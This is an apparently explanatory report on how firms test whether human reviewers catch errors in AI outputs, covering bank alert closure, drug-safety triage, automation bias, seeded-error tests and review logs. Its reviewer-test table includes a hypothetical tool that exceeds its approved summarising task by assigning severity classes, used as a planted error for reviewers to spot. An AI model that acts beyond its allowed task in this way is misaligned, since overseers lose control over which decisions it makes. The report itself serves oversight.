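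However, automatic closure leaves a poorer record. An investigator who closes an alert writes down why, but the model left only a score, and one of the bank's data scientists doubted that anyone could fully explain its closures. Responsibility also shifted from investigators to the developers, because investigators did not answer for alerts they had never seen.

Current guidance leaves banks a lot of room. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, holds boards and senior management responsible for AI that influences risk decisions (*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime*, 2026). They must be able to explain how the bank validates outcomes and manages bias, drift and over-reliance. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), consulted on draft monitoring guidelines from June to September. According to the software vendor Zyphe, the draft allows AI with "effective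 human oversight, where needed". The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026), describes the guidelines' aim as proportionate, risk-based monitoring. US regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the consultancy Stout advises banks to take it into account when they modernise transaction monitoring.

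"Where needed" is much weaker than the FDA's demand, in medicines manufacturing, that a person clear every output of an AI agent. A bank that wants to close alerts without anyone reading them would have to argue that oversight of each one isn't needed. To make that argument, the bank has to explain and agree how likely the model is to miss suspicious activity, according to *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks.

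Published results seldom include that figure. HKMA describes a global bank that replaced static rules with an AI platform, cut false positives by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a one-month deployment to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The share of alerts that proved useful rose from 61% to over 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Useful alerts therefore rose from about 129 a month to about 269, so the three analysts found more and wasted less time. But these figures count only accounts that raised an alert, so they don't measure how many mules raised none.

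Sorting can leave a very large number of cases unseen. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), a ranking set to produce few false alarms picks out the small subset of alerts most likely to be laundering, but misses most of the laundering. The paper acknowledges this and relies on tips, shared intelligence and audits to find more. Fixed rules are hardly better. In one hypothetical scenario, they would raise about 533,000 alerts a day. At 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, reading them all would take nearly 30,000 analysts, so a real team would have to pick alerts arbitrarily.

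### Reports of side effects

Staff in drug safety, or pharmacovigilance, have a similar queue. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and the World Health Organization's global database, VigiBase, holds 44 million of these reports. Staff look for duplicates, decide whether each reaction is serious, and judge whether the medicine may have caused it. Statistical programs then search for medicines and reactions that appear together unusually often, and experts investigate these "signals".

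The main international text on AI in this work is CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report by regulators, companies and academics. Under the report, the amount of human review depends on the risk. If nobody approves or supervises the AI's outputs, the organisation has to justify this with a risk assessment and take measures to reduce the risk. An organisation can start by reviewing a high share of outputs and move to a smaller share as evidence of good performance builds up.

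An AI reads each report and proposes whether to class the case as serious or non-serious, and a person can confirm or change that class. If the AI misses serious cases, CIOMS suggests reviewing every case the AI classed as non-serious until staff understand the problem. The missed cases are in this group, and checking the cases classed as serious would reveal only those whose seriousness the AI had exaggerated. Staff have to check some non-serious cases even before they know of a problem, because otherwise they won't discover that the AI is missing serious ones.

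The AI suggests whether a reported event is linked to the medicine, and a drug-safety physician decides. CIOMS describes a model from about 2022 that a company trained on 50,000 past cases and tested on 20,000 others. It found 90% of the links that medical experts had found, and 77.8% of the links it proposed matched theirs. At those rates, for every 1,000 links the experts had found, it would miss 100 and add about 257 that they had rejected. Experts often disagree about such links, so these figures measure agreement with earlier assessors more than correctness.

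Duplicates are the hardest to review because software has to compare billions of pairs of reports. One regulator in the CIOMS report has screened over 30 million reports this way and adds about 8,000 a day. People can't confirm the output, and the regulator doesn't yet have a solid plan for checking its quality. But reviewers see the groups of suspected duplicates when they study a set of cases, and CIOMS concludes that this eliminates the risk for those studies.

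That conclusion seems too generous, because the software leaves suspected duplicates out of the calculations that help decide which sets of cases anyone studies. If it wrongly treats four patients as one, a reaction may look too rare to investigate, and then no reviewer will open the file that shows the mistake. CIOMS acknowledges that nobody has yet investigated how removing duplicates affects these calculations.

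*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for the software used on VigiBase. A doctor examined 100 pairs flagged by each version, and the researchers tested how many known duplicates each version found in several collections.

| | Flagged pairs that were duplicates | Known duplicates found |
|---|---:|---:|
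| Older version, medicines | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, medicines | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

Even with the new version, nearly half the flagged pairs of medicine reports were not duplicates. Some of the duplicates it missed were impossible to identify from VigiBase, which holds less detail than national databases.

The averages also hid a much worse problem. The software gives a pair of reports more points for sharing something rare, since two reports of an unusual medicine are more likely to describe the same patient than two reports of paracetamol. But the older version measured rarity worldwide, so it could mistake different patients for the same one in places where a mass treatment campaign had made an otherwise unusual medicine routine.

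Removing the suspected duplicates that the older version flagged would have cut one African country's reports from 19,042 to 13,363, a loss of 30%. The doctor checked 15 flagged pairs from that country and 15 from a second African country and found no true duplicates. With samples this small, up to 18% of each country's flagged pairs could still have been duplicates, but most flags were clearly wrong. The new version uses each country's own reporting rates and would remove 286 reports in the first country instead of 5,679.

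### A random check of closed alerts

A bank that closes low-ranked alerts unread can check a random sample of them. In an invented example, a bank's rules raise 20,000 alerts, of which 400 are real. It closes the lowest-ranked 10,000, which contain 8 of the real ones. Analysts read the other half, which contains the remaining 392, or 98%. The bank doesn't know how many real alerts it closed, so an investigator checks 500 of the closed alerts at random.

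Each of the 8 has a 5% chance of being in the sample (500 ÷ 10,000) and a 95% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample contains none of them is about

0.95⁸ = 0.66.

About two times in three, the check finds nothing even though the pile contains real cases. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the bank has to check a share *f* of the closed alerts such that

(1 − *f*)⁸ = 0.05, which gives *f* = 0.31.

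That is about 3,100 alerts. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than 1,000 hours, nearly a third of the time saved by closing the 10,000.

Finding no real alerts in a sample of 500 still limits how many the closed pile is likely to contain. If it contained 58, the sample would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so the bank can be fairly confident that there are no more than 58. But if there were 58, the ranking would have kept only 392 of 450 real alerts, or 87%. The clean sample therefore doesn't show that the ranking is safe, since it could still be losing about one real alert in eight.

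If conditions stayed the same from month to month and the bank checked 500 closed alerts a month, it would have a 96% chance of finding at least one real case within eight months. But launderers may have changed their methods by then, in which case the early samples would no longer be relevant.

The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every real case they see. If they recognise only 70%, the chance that a check of 500 finds none rises from 66% to 75%.

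Banks can also use what the Wolfsberg Group calls below-the-line testing, in which they lower the cut-off and review the additional alerts. This is efficient when the missed cases scored just below the cut-off. If 6 of the 8 real alerts are among the 1,000 just below it, investigators could find all six by reading those 1,000. Below-the-line testing won't find a case that the model mistakes for ordinary shopping and ranks near the bottom, so a bank also needs random checks.

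### When closing alerts finds more crime

Losing 8 real alerts may still be worthwhile, because analysts who read everything also miss cases. Suppose they rush through all 20,000 alerts and recognise 80% of the real ones, which is 320. If the bank closes half the queue, they have twice as long for each remaining alert. They then need to recognise only 82% of the remaining 392 real alerts to find as many as before. If they recognised 90%, they would find 353.

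Some evidence suggests that long queues of false alarms make reviewers less accurate. Barrett and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which human assessors, overwhelmed by false positives, misclassified some real duplicates. CIOMS cites research showing that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones. But closing half the queue raises the share of real alerts only from 2% to 3.9%, so they would still be rare. Gerlings and Constantiou also found that the alerts left for investigators were more complex, which would take up some of the time saved.

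This trade-off depends heavily on how good the ranking is. The 2021 study of alert optimisation found that a model could remove 80% of false positives while keeping over 90% of the truly suspicious alerts. In an older test at Norway's DNB Bank, cited in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. The table applies these rates to the invented queue.

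| Ranking | Alerts left to read | Real alerts among them | Share analysts must recognise to find 320 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented example | 10,000 | 392 | 82% |
| 2021 study | 4,280 | 360 | 89% |
| DNB test | 9,800 | 320 | 100% |

Reaching 89% seems possible with the 2021 model, because analysts would have almost five times as long for each alert. If they used the DNB model, they would have to make no mistakes to match the rushed analysts.

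The bank also has to leave the saved time with its analysts. If it halves the team instead, the remaining analysts will probably still recognise 80% of the real alerts they read and find about 314, six fewer than before. HKMA wants banks to use AI to improve detection as well as efficiency, but a smaller team is much easier to measure than six missed cases. Missed cases also don't lead to complaints from launderers, as wrongly blocked payments do from customers.

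### Learning from past analysts' decisions

Banks mostly have only their own analysts' verdicts on which alerts are real, whereas the example so far has assumed that someone knows. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), banks seldom learn promptly, if at all, whether a case they reported was really laundering. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, describes its laundering labels as internal conclusions from limited investigations, which staff carried out without telling the customer.

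A wrong verdict can then lead to more like it. Suppose analysts closed alerts on students' accounts because students often send each other small sums, but some of these students were money mules. The bank's records list their alerts as false alarms, so a model trained on those records gives similar alerts low scores. The bank closes those alerts unread, so nobody has another chance to correct the mistake.

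Suppose earlier analysts recognised 300 of the 400 real alerts and wrongly closed the other 100. The model keeps 294 of the 300 in the upper half of the queue, so the bank reports that it catches 98%. If the model puts 60 of the other 100 in the lower half, it actually catches 334 of the 400, or about 84%. A random check by the same analysts may not reveal this, because they would probably close those alerts again.

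The people who check closed alerts should therefore not see the score, and they need more time and information than an ordinary analyst has. Their findings can also be added to the training data, which would otherwise contain no new verdicts on low-ranked alerts. The Wolfsberg Group recommends reassessing the quality of old reports before training a model on them. It also favours combining rules, models trained on past verdicts, and models designed to detect unusual behaviour without using verdicts.

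A new model can find cases that the old system ranked too low. At one large bank in the HKMA report, a new model rated as high-risk a group of customers whom the rules had rated medium. The bank escalated 70% of them for investigation and ended its relationship with 40% over concerns about financial crime. This suggests that the rules had rated some real cases too low, though the bank's own staff decided which customers to escalate and which to drop.

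Cases that come to light in other ways are better evidence. In Hong Kong, a taskforce of police, banks and HKMA shares details of suspicious accounts linked to crimes under investigation. A bank could take 50 such accounts among its own customers and look up what happened to their earlier alerts. If the model had closed the alerts on 10 of them, that would be a warning even if random checks had found no errors. The test is imperfect, since the crimes police discover may differ from those that go undiscovered, but it doesn't rely on the analysts whose decisions trained the model.

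## Qualifying reviewers and testing whether they catch errors

A reviewer's signature on an AI-drafted deviation report shows that the reviewer approved it, but not whether they checked it. Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that, in safety-critical engineering, an authorised person's acceptance doesn't establish that the work is correct, and that a rule requiring people to review everything doesn't record what they checked or against which specification.

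A company that relies on review has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Ordinary work contains few known errors, so someone usually has to plant some.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Some of the best evidence on how professionals handle language model errors comes from doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Half received error-free advice, while the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the AI.

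Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from missing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

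In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a false finding, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 63% of readings without the AI and in 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave an all-clear in 63% either way, though each group made only 30 such readings.

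The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which experience protected radiologists less. They rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

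Automation bias isn't inevitable. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms corrected wrong first opinions more readily when they came from an AI than from a colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found.

Reliance on AI can also change from case to case. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors make a diagnosis, see an AI's diagnosis and then make a final decision. When the two diagnoses differed and the AI was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 26% of the time if they had just reported high trust in it, and 8% of the time otherwise. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A run of good outputs may therefore make a reviewer less likely to catch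 the next bad one.

Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were visible.

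The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the share of cancers, but the result fits many experiments in which people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and require more evidence before reporting one. In AI review, errors become rarer as the model improves, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Falling attention is a separate problem, and it probably matters more in some jobs than others. Research on it began with radar operators, who detected less the longer they watched. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found mostly the opposite in people reading mammograms, and suggests this is partly because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished. By that reasoning, an operator watching a moving line is at more risk than a Qualified Person reading a batch file.

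The Qualified Person still needs enough time to check each output properly. If each check takes 12 minutes and the schedule assigns 60 outputs a day, the checks would take 12 hours. People also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

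In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) worries that specialists who hand routine cases to an AI will lose the practice they need to recognise its mistakes. The evidence on this is conflicting and comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called polyps.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found a precancerous polyp in 28.4% of them before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. But Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no significant loss when they followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was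 withdrawn.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but its margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better without it than those who had trained without AI. Each study had so few doctors that a company can't assume either outcome for its own inspectors, so it should test them without AI from time to time.

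### Qualifying a person for a system, a version and a use

Drapeau argues that a company should qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, against criteria set in advance, because nobody can be "AI qualified" in general. If the person, system, version, task or criteria change, the company has to reassess the qualification. A reviewer qualified on version 3.2 of a tool that summarises packaging deviations would not automatically be qualified on version 3.3, or on deviations in sterile filling. The company also has to show that the AI can do the task, because a good reviewer can't make up for an unsuitable tool.

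Drapeau's template is the aseptic process simulation, which makers of sterile medicines already use. Staff run the filling process with a nutrient medium in place of the medicine and carry out all the usual interventions, and the company then checks whether microbes grow. The result applies to the process and the operators together. Drapeau recalls a simulation that failed because of an operator's technique, a problem that improving the room would not have fixed. The draft EU annex similarly asks companies to monitor operators who use a less-tested AI model.

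He would test whether reviewers catch specific failures under the time pressure of normal work, instead of asking whether they understand AI risk. The first four skills in this table come from him, and the examples are based on the failed dissolution test of batch 118.

| Skill | Planted error | What a successful reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an invented reference | The report cites a past deviation that doesn't exist | Looks it up and finds nothing |
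| Spot an unsupported cause | "Extended mixing caused the failure", with no trial batches | Asks for evidence that separates the causes |
| Spot an altered value | The average result of 71% appears as 77% | Compares it with the laboratory record |
| Notice that the AI has exceeded its task | A tool approved only to summarise also assigns a severity class | Disregards the class and reports the problem |
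| Spot an omission | The summary leaves out an earlier failing test | Finds the test in the laboratory's system |

The comparison with sterile filling is limited because a test with planted errors covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A nutrient medium supports many kinds of microbe, so it can reveal contamination nobody foresaw.

The proposal could also require a lot of testing. If each of 20 reviewers is tested on three uses, with 59 planted errors per use, every new version of the model requires 3,540 planted errors. A company could run the full test when a reviewer starts or a use changes. For a new version, it could first compare the old and new models on the same cases, then test reviewers only on the kinds of error that have become more common or harder to see.

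### Seeding errors in real work

A qualification test shows what reviewers can do when they know they are being tested. To learn whether they catch errors during routine work, the company has to hide seeded errors among real cases.

The best errors to plant in a reviewer test are copies of mistakes the AI has made. To create one, an expert takes a correct summary of a closed case and changes one detail, such as a percentage. A second expert confirms that the new version is wrong and that a reviewer could detect the error from the available records. The test should include errors that would do serious harm as well as common ones. It also needs outputs that experts have confirmed are correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

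The seeded cases have to look like the other cases in the queue. Evans and colleagues gave each seeded mammogram a fictitious name, number and history, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part. Reviewers in a company should likewise know that some cases are seeded, but not when.

The number of seeded errors can also affect the catch rate. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the company seeds errors in another 1%, reviewers encounter twice as many errors and may search harder. The measured catch rate then applies while seeding continues, but would probably be too high if the company stopped.

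A false value in a real batch record would breach data-integrity rules and could harm a patient. The company should therefore build seeded cases from fictitious batches or from copied records that have no connection to batch release, and someone outside the review team should keep the list of them. The software has to intercept every seeded case whatever the reviewer decides, because an approved case is more dangerous than a rejected one. If the seeded item is a real object, such as a cracked vial, staff should give it a hidden mark and count the seeded items before and after the test. If one is missing, nothing should leave the line until they find it.

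Finally, the reviewer learns that the case was seeded, sees the error and opens the record that contradicts it. This should happen soon after the decision, whether or not the reviewer caught the error. Managers should be careful with individual scores, since workers in an earlier experiment gained less from AI when others could see how much they relied on it.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

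Airports have for many years used threat-image projection to test whether X-ray screeners catch threats. It adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag, and the screener learns right after responding that the threat was fictitious. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and found 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a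 bag or suitcase.

A high score on seeded errors can therefore partly reflect skill at recognising fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different setting and isn't directly comparable, but the size of the gap is a reason not to assume that reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones. A company can check whether its seeded errors are realistic by mixing them with real AI errors and asking experienced reviewers to tell them apart.

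Seeding may also improve detection directly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with almost no false alarms.

However, when students had to look for both a T and an O, seeding only one of the letters did not make them better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers seeded most often. Reviewers reading reports may behave differently from students searching for letters, but a company that seeds only altered numbers could well end up with reviewers who check numbers and overlook unsupported claims about causes.

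### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch 55 of 60 seeded errors (92%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 96%, so a company that requires 90% still doesn't know whether they meet it. If they catch 48 the following month, even that large a drop could be due to chance.

To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 95% of errors, the company needs enough seeded errors that someone who catches exactly 95% would be unlikely to find them all:

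0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = 59.

The reviewer has to catch all 59 seeded errors. Tan's approximation is that after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 5% here. If the company wants to allow one miss, it needs 93 seeded errors, or 124 to allow two.

About seven in ten reviewers who really catch 98% of errors would fail this test, because each has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.98⁵⁹ = 0.30). If people could repeat the test until they passed, weaker reviewers would eventually pass too. A company could instead use a longer test that allows a few misses, or accept a lower standard for outputs where an error does little harm.

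Another option is to test the team as a whole. If each reviewer gets two seeded errors a week, one reviewer needs about seven months to see 59, while a team of 15 sees that many in two weeks. But the team's average can hide a reviewer who needs help. If 14 reviewers catch 97% and one catches 30%, the team still catches about 92%.

The average can also hide a type of error that reviewers often miss. Suppose 10 of the 60 seeded errors were altered values and all five misses were among them. Reviewers would have caught all 50 of the other errors but only half the altered values, with an interval from 24% to 76%. Seeding more altered values over the next month would then be more useful than running another general test.

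### What to log and how to read it

Seeded errors cover only the mistakes that somebody planted, so the company also needs a log of real decisions. For each case it should record:

- the reviewer's first judgement, if they made one before seeing the AI output;
- the AI output, with the model's version and any confidence score;
- the final decision and the reason for any change;
- the time taken and the records the reviewer opened;
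- the truth, when a retest, complaint or later investigation reveals it.

Reviewers' first judgements, made before they see the AI's answer, are needed to interpret their agreement with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a reviewer may agree with the AI because they had already reached the same answer. If a reviewer's first judgement matches the AI's in 900 of 1,000 cases, only the other 100 can show whether they deferred to it. The paper describes a measure called the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's.

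Review time is weaker evidence. An expert may need only seconds for a routine case, and a slow review may include time spent on a phone call. But nobody can properly check a 40-page procedure in 20 seconds, and if a reviewer's usual time halves after a few months, their work is worth checking.

Once the correct answer is known, every decision belongs to one of four groups: the reviewer followed the AI when it was right, followed it when it was wrong, overrode it when it was right, or overrode it when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses these groups to code its experiment. The invented log below covers 1,000 outputs at each of two plants.

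| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI right, reviewer followed it | 989 | 948 |
| AI right, reviewer overrode it | 1 | 2 |
| AI wrong, reviewer overrode it | 9 | 8 |
| AI wrong, reviewer followed it | 1 | 42 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors with AI alone | 10 | 50 |
| Errors with people alone | 40 | 30 |
| Errors with people and AI | 2 | 44 |

Reviewers at both plants overrode 1% of outputs. At Plant A, the rate was low because the model was accurate, and reviewers caught 9 of its 10 errors. At Plant B, reviewers caught only 8 of 50 errors.

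The people-alone row helps explain why. Plant B's reviewers would make 30 errors without the AI but make 44 with it, so they have the skill to do better and are relying on the AI too much. If they made 60 errors alone, the likelier explanation would be that they lack the knowledge or the records to judge these cases. The company can estimate the people-alone row by hiding the AI output on a random sample of cases.

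It also has to determine the correct answer for a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. If experts re-examine only the overrides, they will miss the 42 errors that Plant B let through.

### Testing the remedies

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output may reduce overreliance. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), trained students searched mammograms, 10% of which had a cancer. They missed 29% of cancers when the computer's marks appeared with the image, and 21% when the marks appeared only after a first judgement. The improvement came from cases where the computer had marked the wrong place. Where it had marked the cancer, students missed more if they had judged first, perhaps because they held on to their first answer. Judging first could therefore increase misses when the AI is very accurate,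 and it also takes longer. Making the AI optional is no substitute, since students who could choose used it on only 34% of images.

Srinivasan and Thomason found that forcing a pause when people's trust in the AI was high reduced overreliance. But Becker and colleagues report that delaying people's responses did not solve the problem of people missing rare targets. A pause may help a reviewer reconsider a disagreement with the AI, but it probably won't make them search for an error they don't expect.

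A second reader roughly doubles the work of review, and Becker and colleagues describe mixed results for rare targets. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two readers with one reader who also received many seeded targets, so that each reader saw the same number of images. Seeding led to more detections but also more false alarms, and it didn't convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from other images. In the first of their two experiments, readers also spent longer on images without a target with seeding (22.8 seconds against 13.5), so seeding took more time than the number of images suggests.

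A second reader can help only by catching what the first reader and the AI both missed. Similarly, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that arbitration corrects an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. The second reader should therefore work without seeing the AI output or the first reader's verdict. Given the cost, most companies would reserve second readers for the outputs that could do the most harm.

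Rotating people between tasks makes more sense on a moving line than for document review, because people who read at their own pace seem to lose less attention. No trial has shown that rotating people through regular shifts without the AI preserves their skill, but these shifts take little effort and also provide the log's figures for people working alone.

General training has worked poorly. The 20-hour course didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan, and Tan cites a 2010 review that concluded training alone doesn't prevent automation bias, even in experts. Practice at finding specific things has more support. Airport screeners need initial and repeated practice with X-ray images to reach and keep a high detection rate, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Training should therefore consist mostly of practice at finding errors that reviewers have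 missed.

Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

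The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped, and errors are much rarer in most quality work than in the trial. A green light on a wrong output could make reviewers less likely to catch the error. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, so the models behind the light may well all miss the same mistake. Before a company relies on a green light, it should seed some errors that get one and check whether reviewers catch them.

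### When to retrain, redesign or remove the review

The company should decide before testing what results would lead it to act, because it is easy to explain away a bad month afterwards.

Retraining suits a reviewer who misses errors that colleagues with the same tools and workload catch. That person should stop reviewing the affected type of output, practise on examples and then pass a test with new ones, because reusing the old examples would mainly test memory.

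If most reviewers miss the same type of error, or catch it only when the AI output is hidden, the company should redesign the work. The cause may be a display that makes the relevant record hard to find or a schedule that allows three minutes for a 12-minute check, and training won't fix either problem.

It is reasonable for a company to remove the review step when reviewers and AI together do no better than the AI alone, with errors weighted by the harm they cause, and redesign hasn't helped. The AI alone must also be good enough for the task, and the evidence must cover the rare, serious errors the reviewer was there to catch. The company must keep checking the AI's decisions at random. It also has to keep the review where the law requires a person's approval. If reviewers there don't catch the AI's errors and the AI isn't safe without them, the company should take the AI out of the decision.
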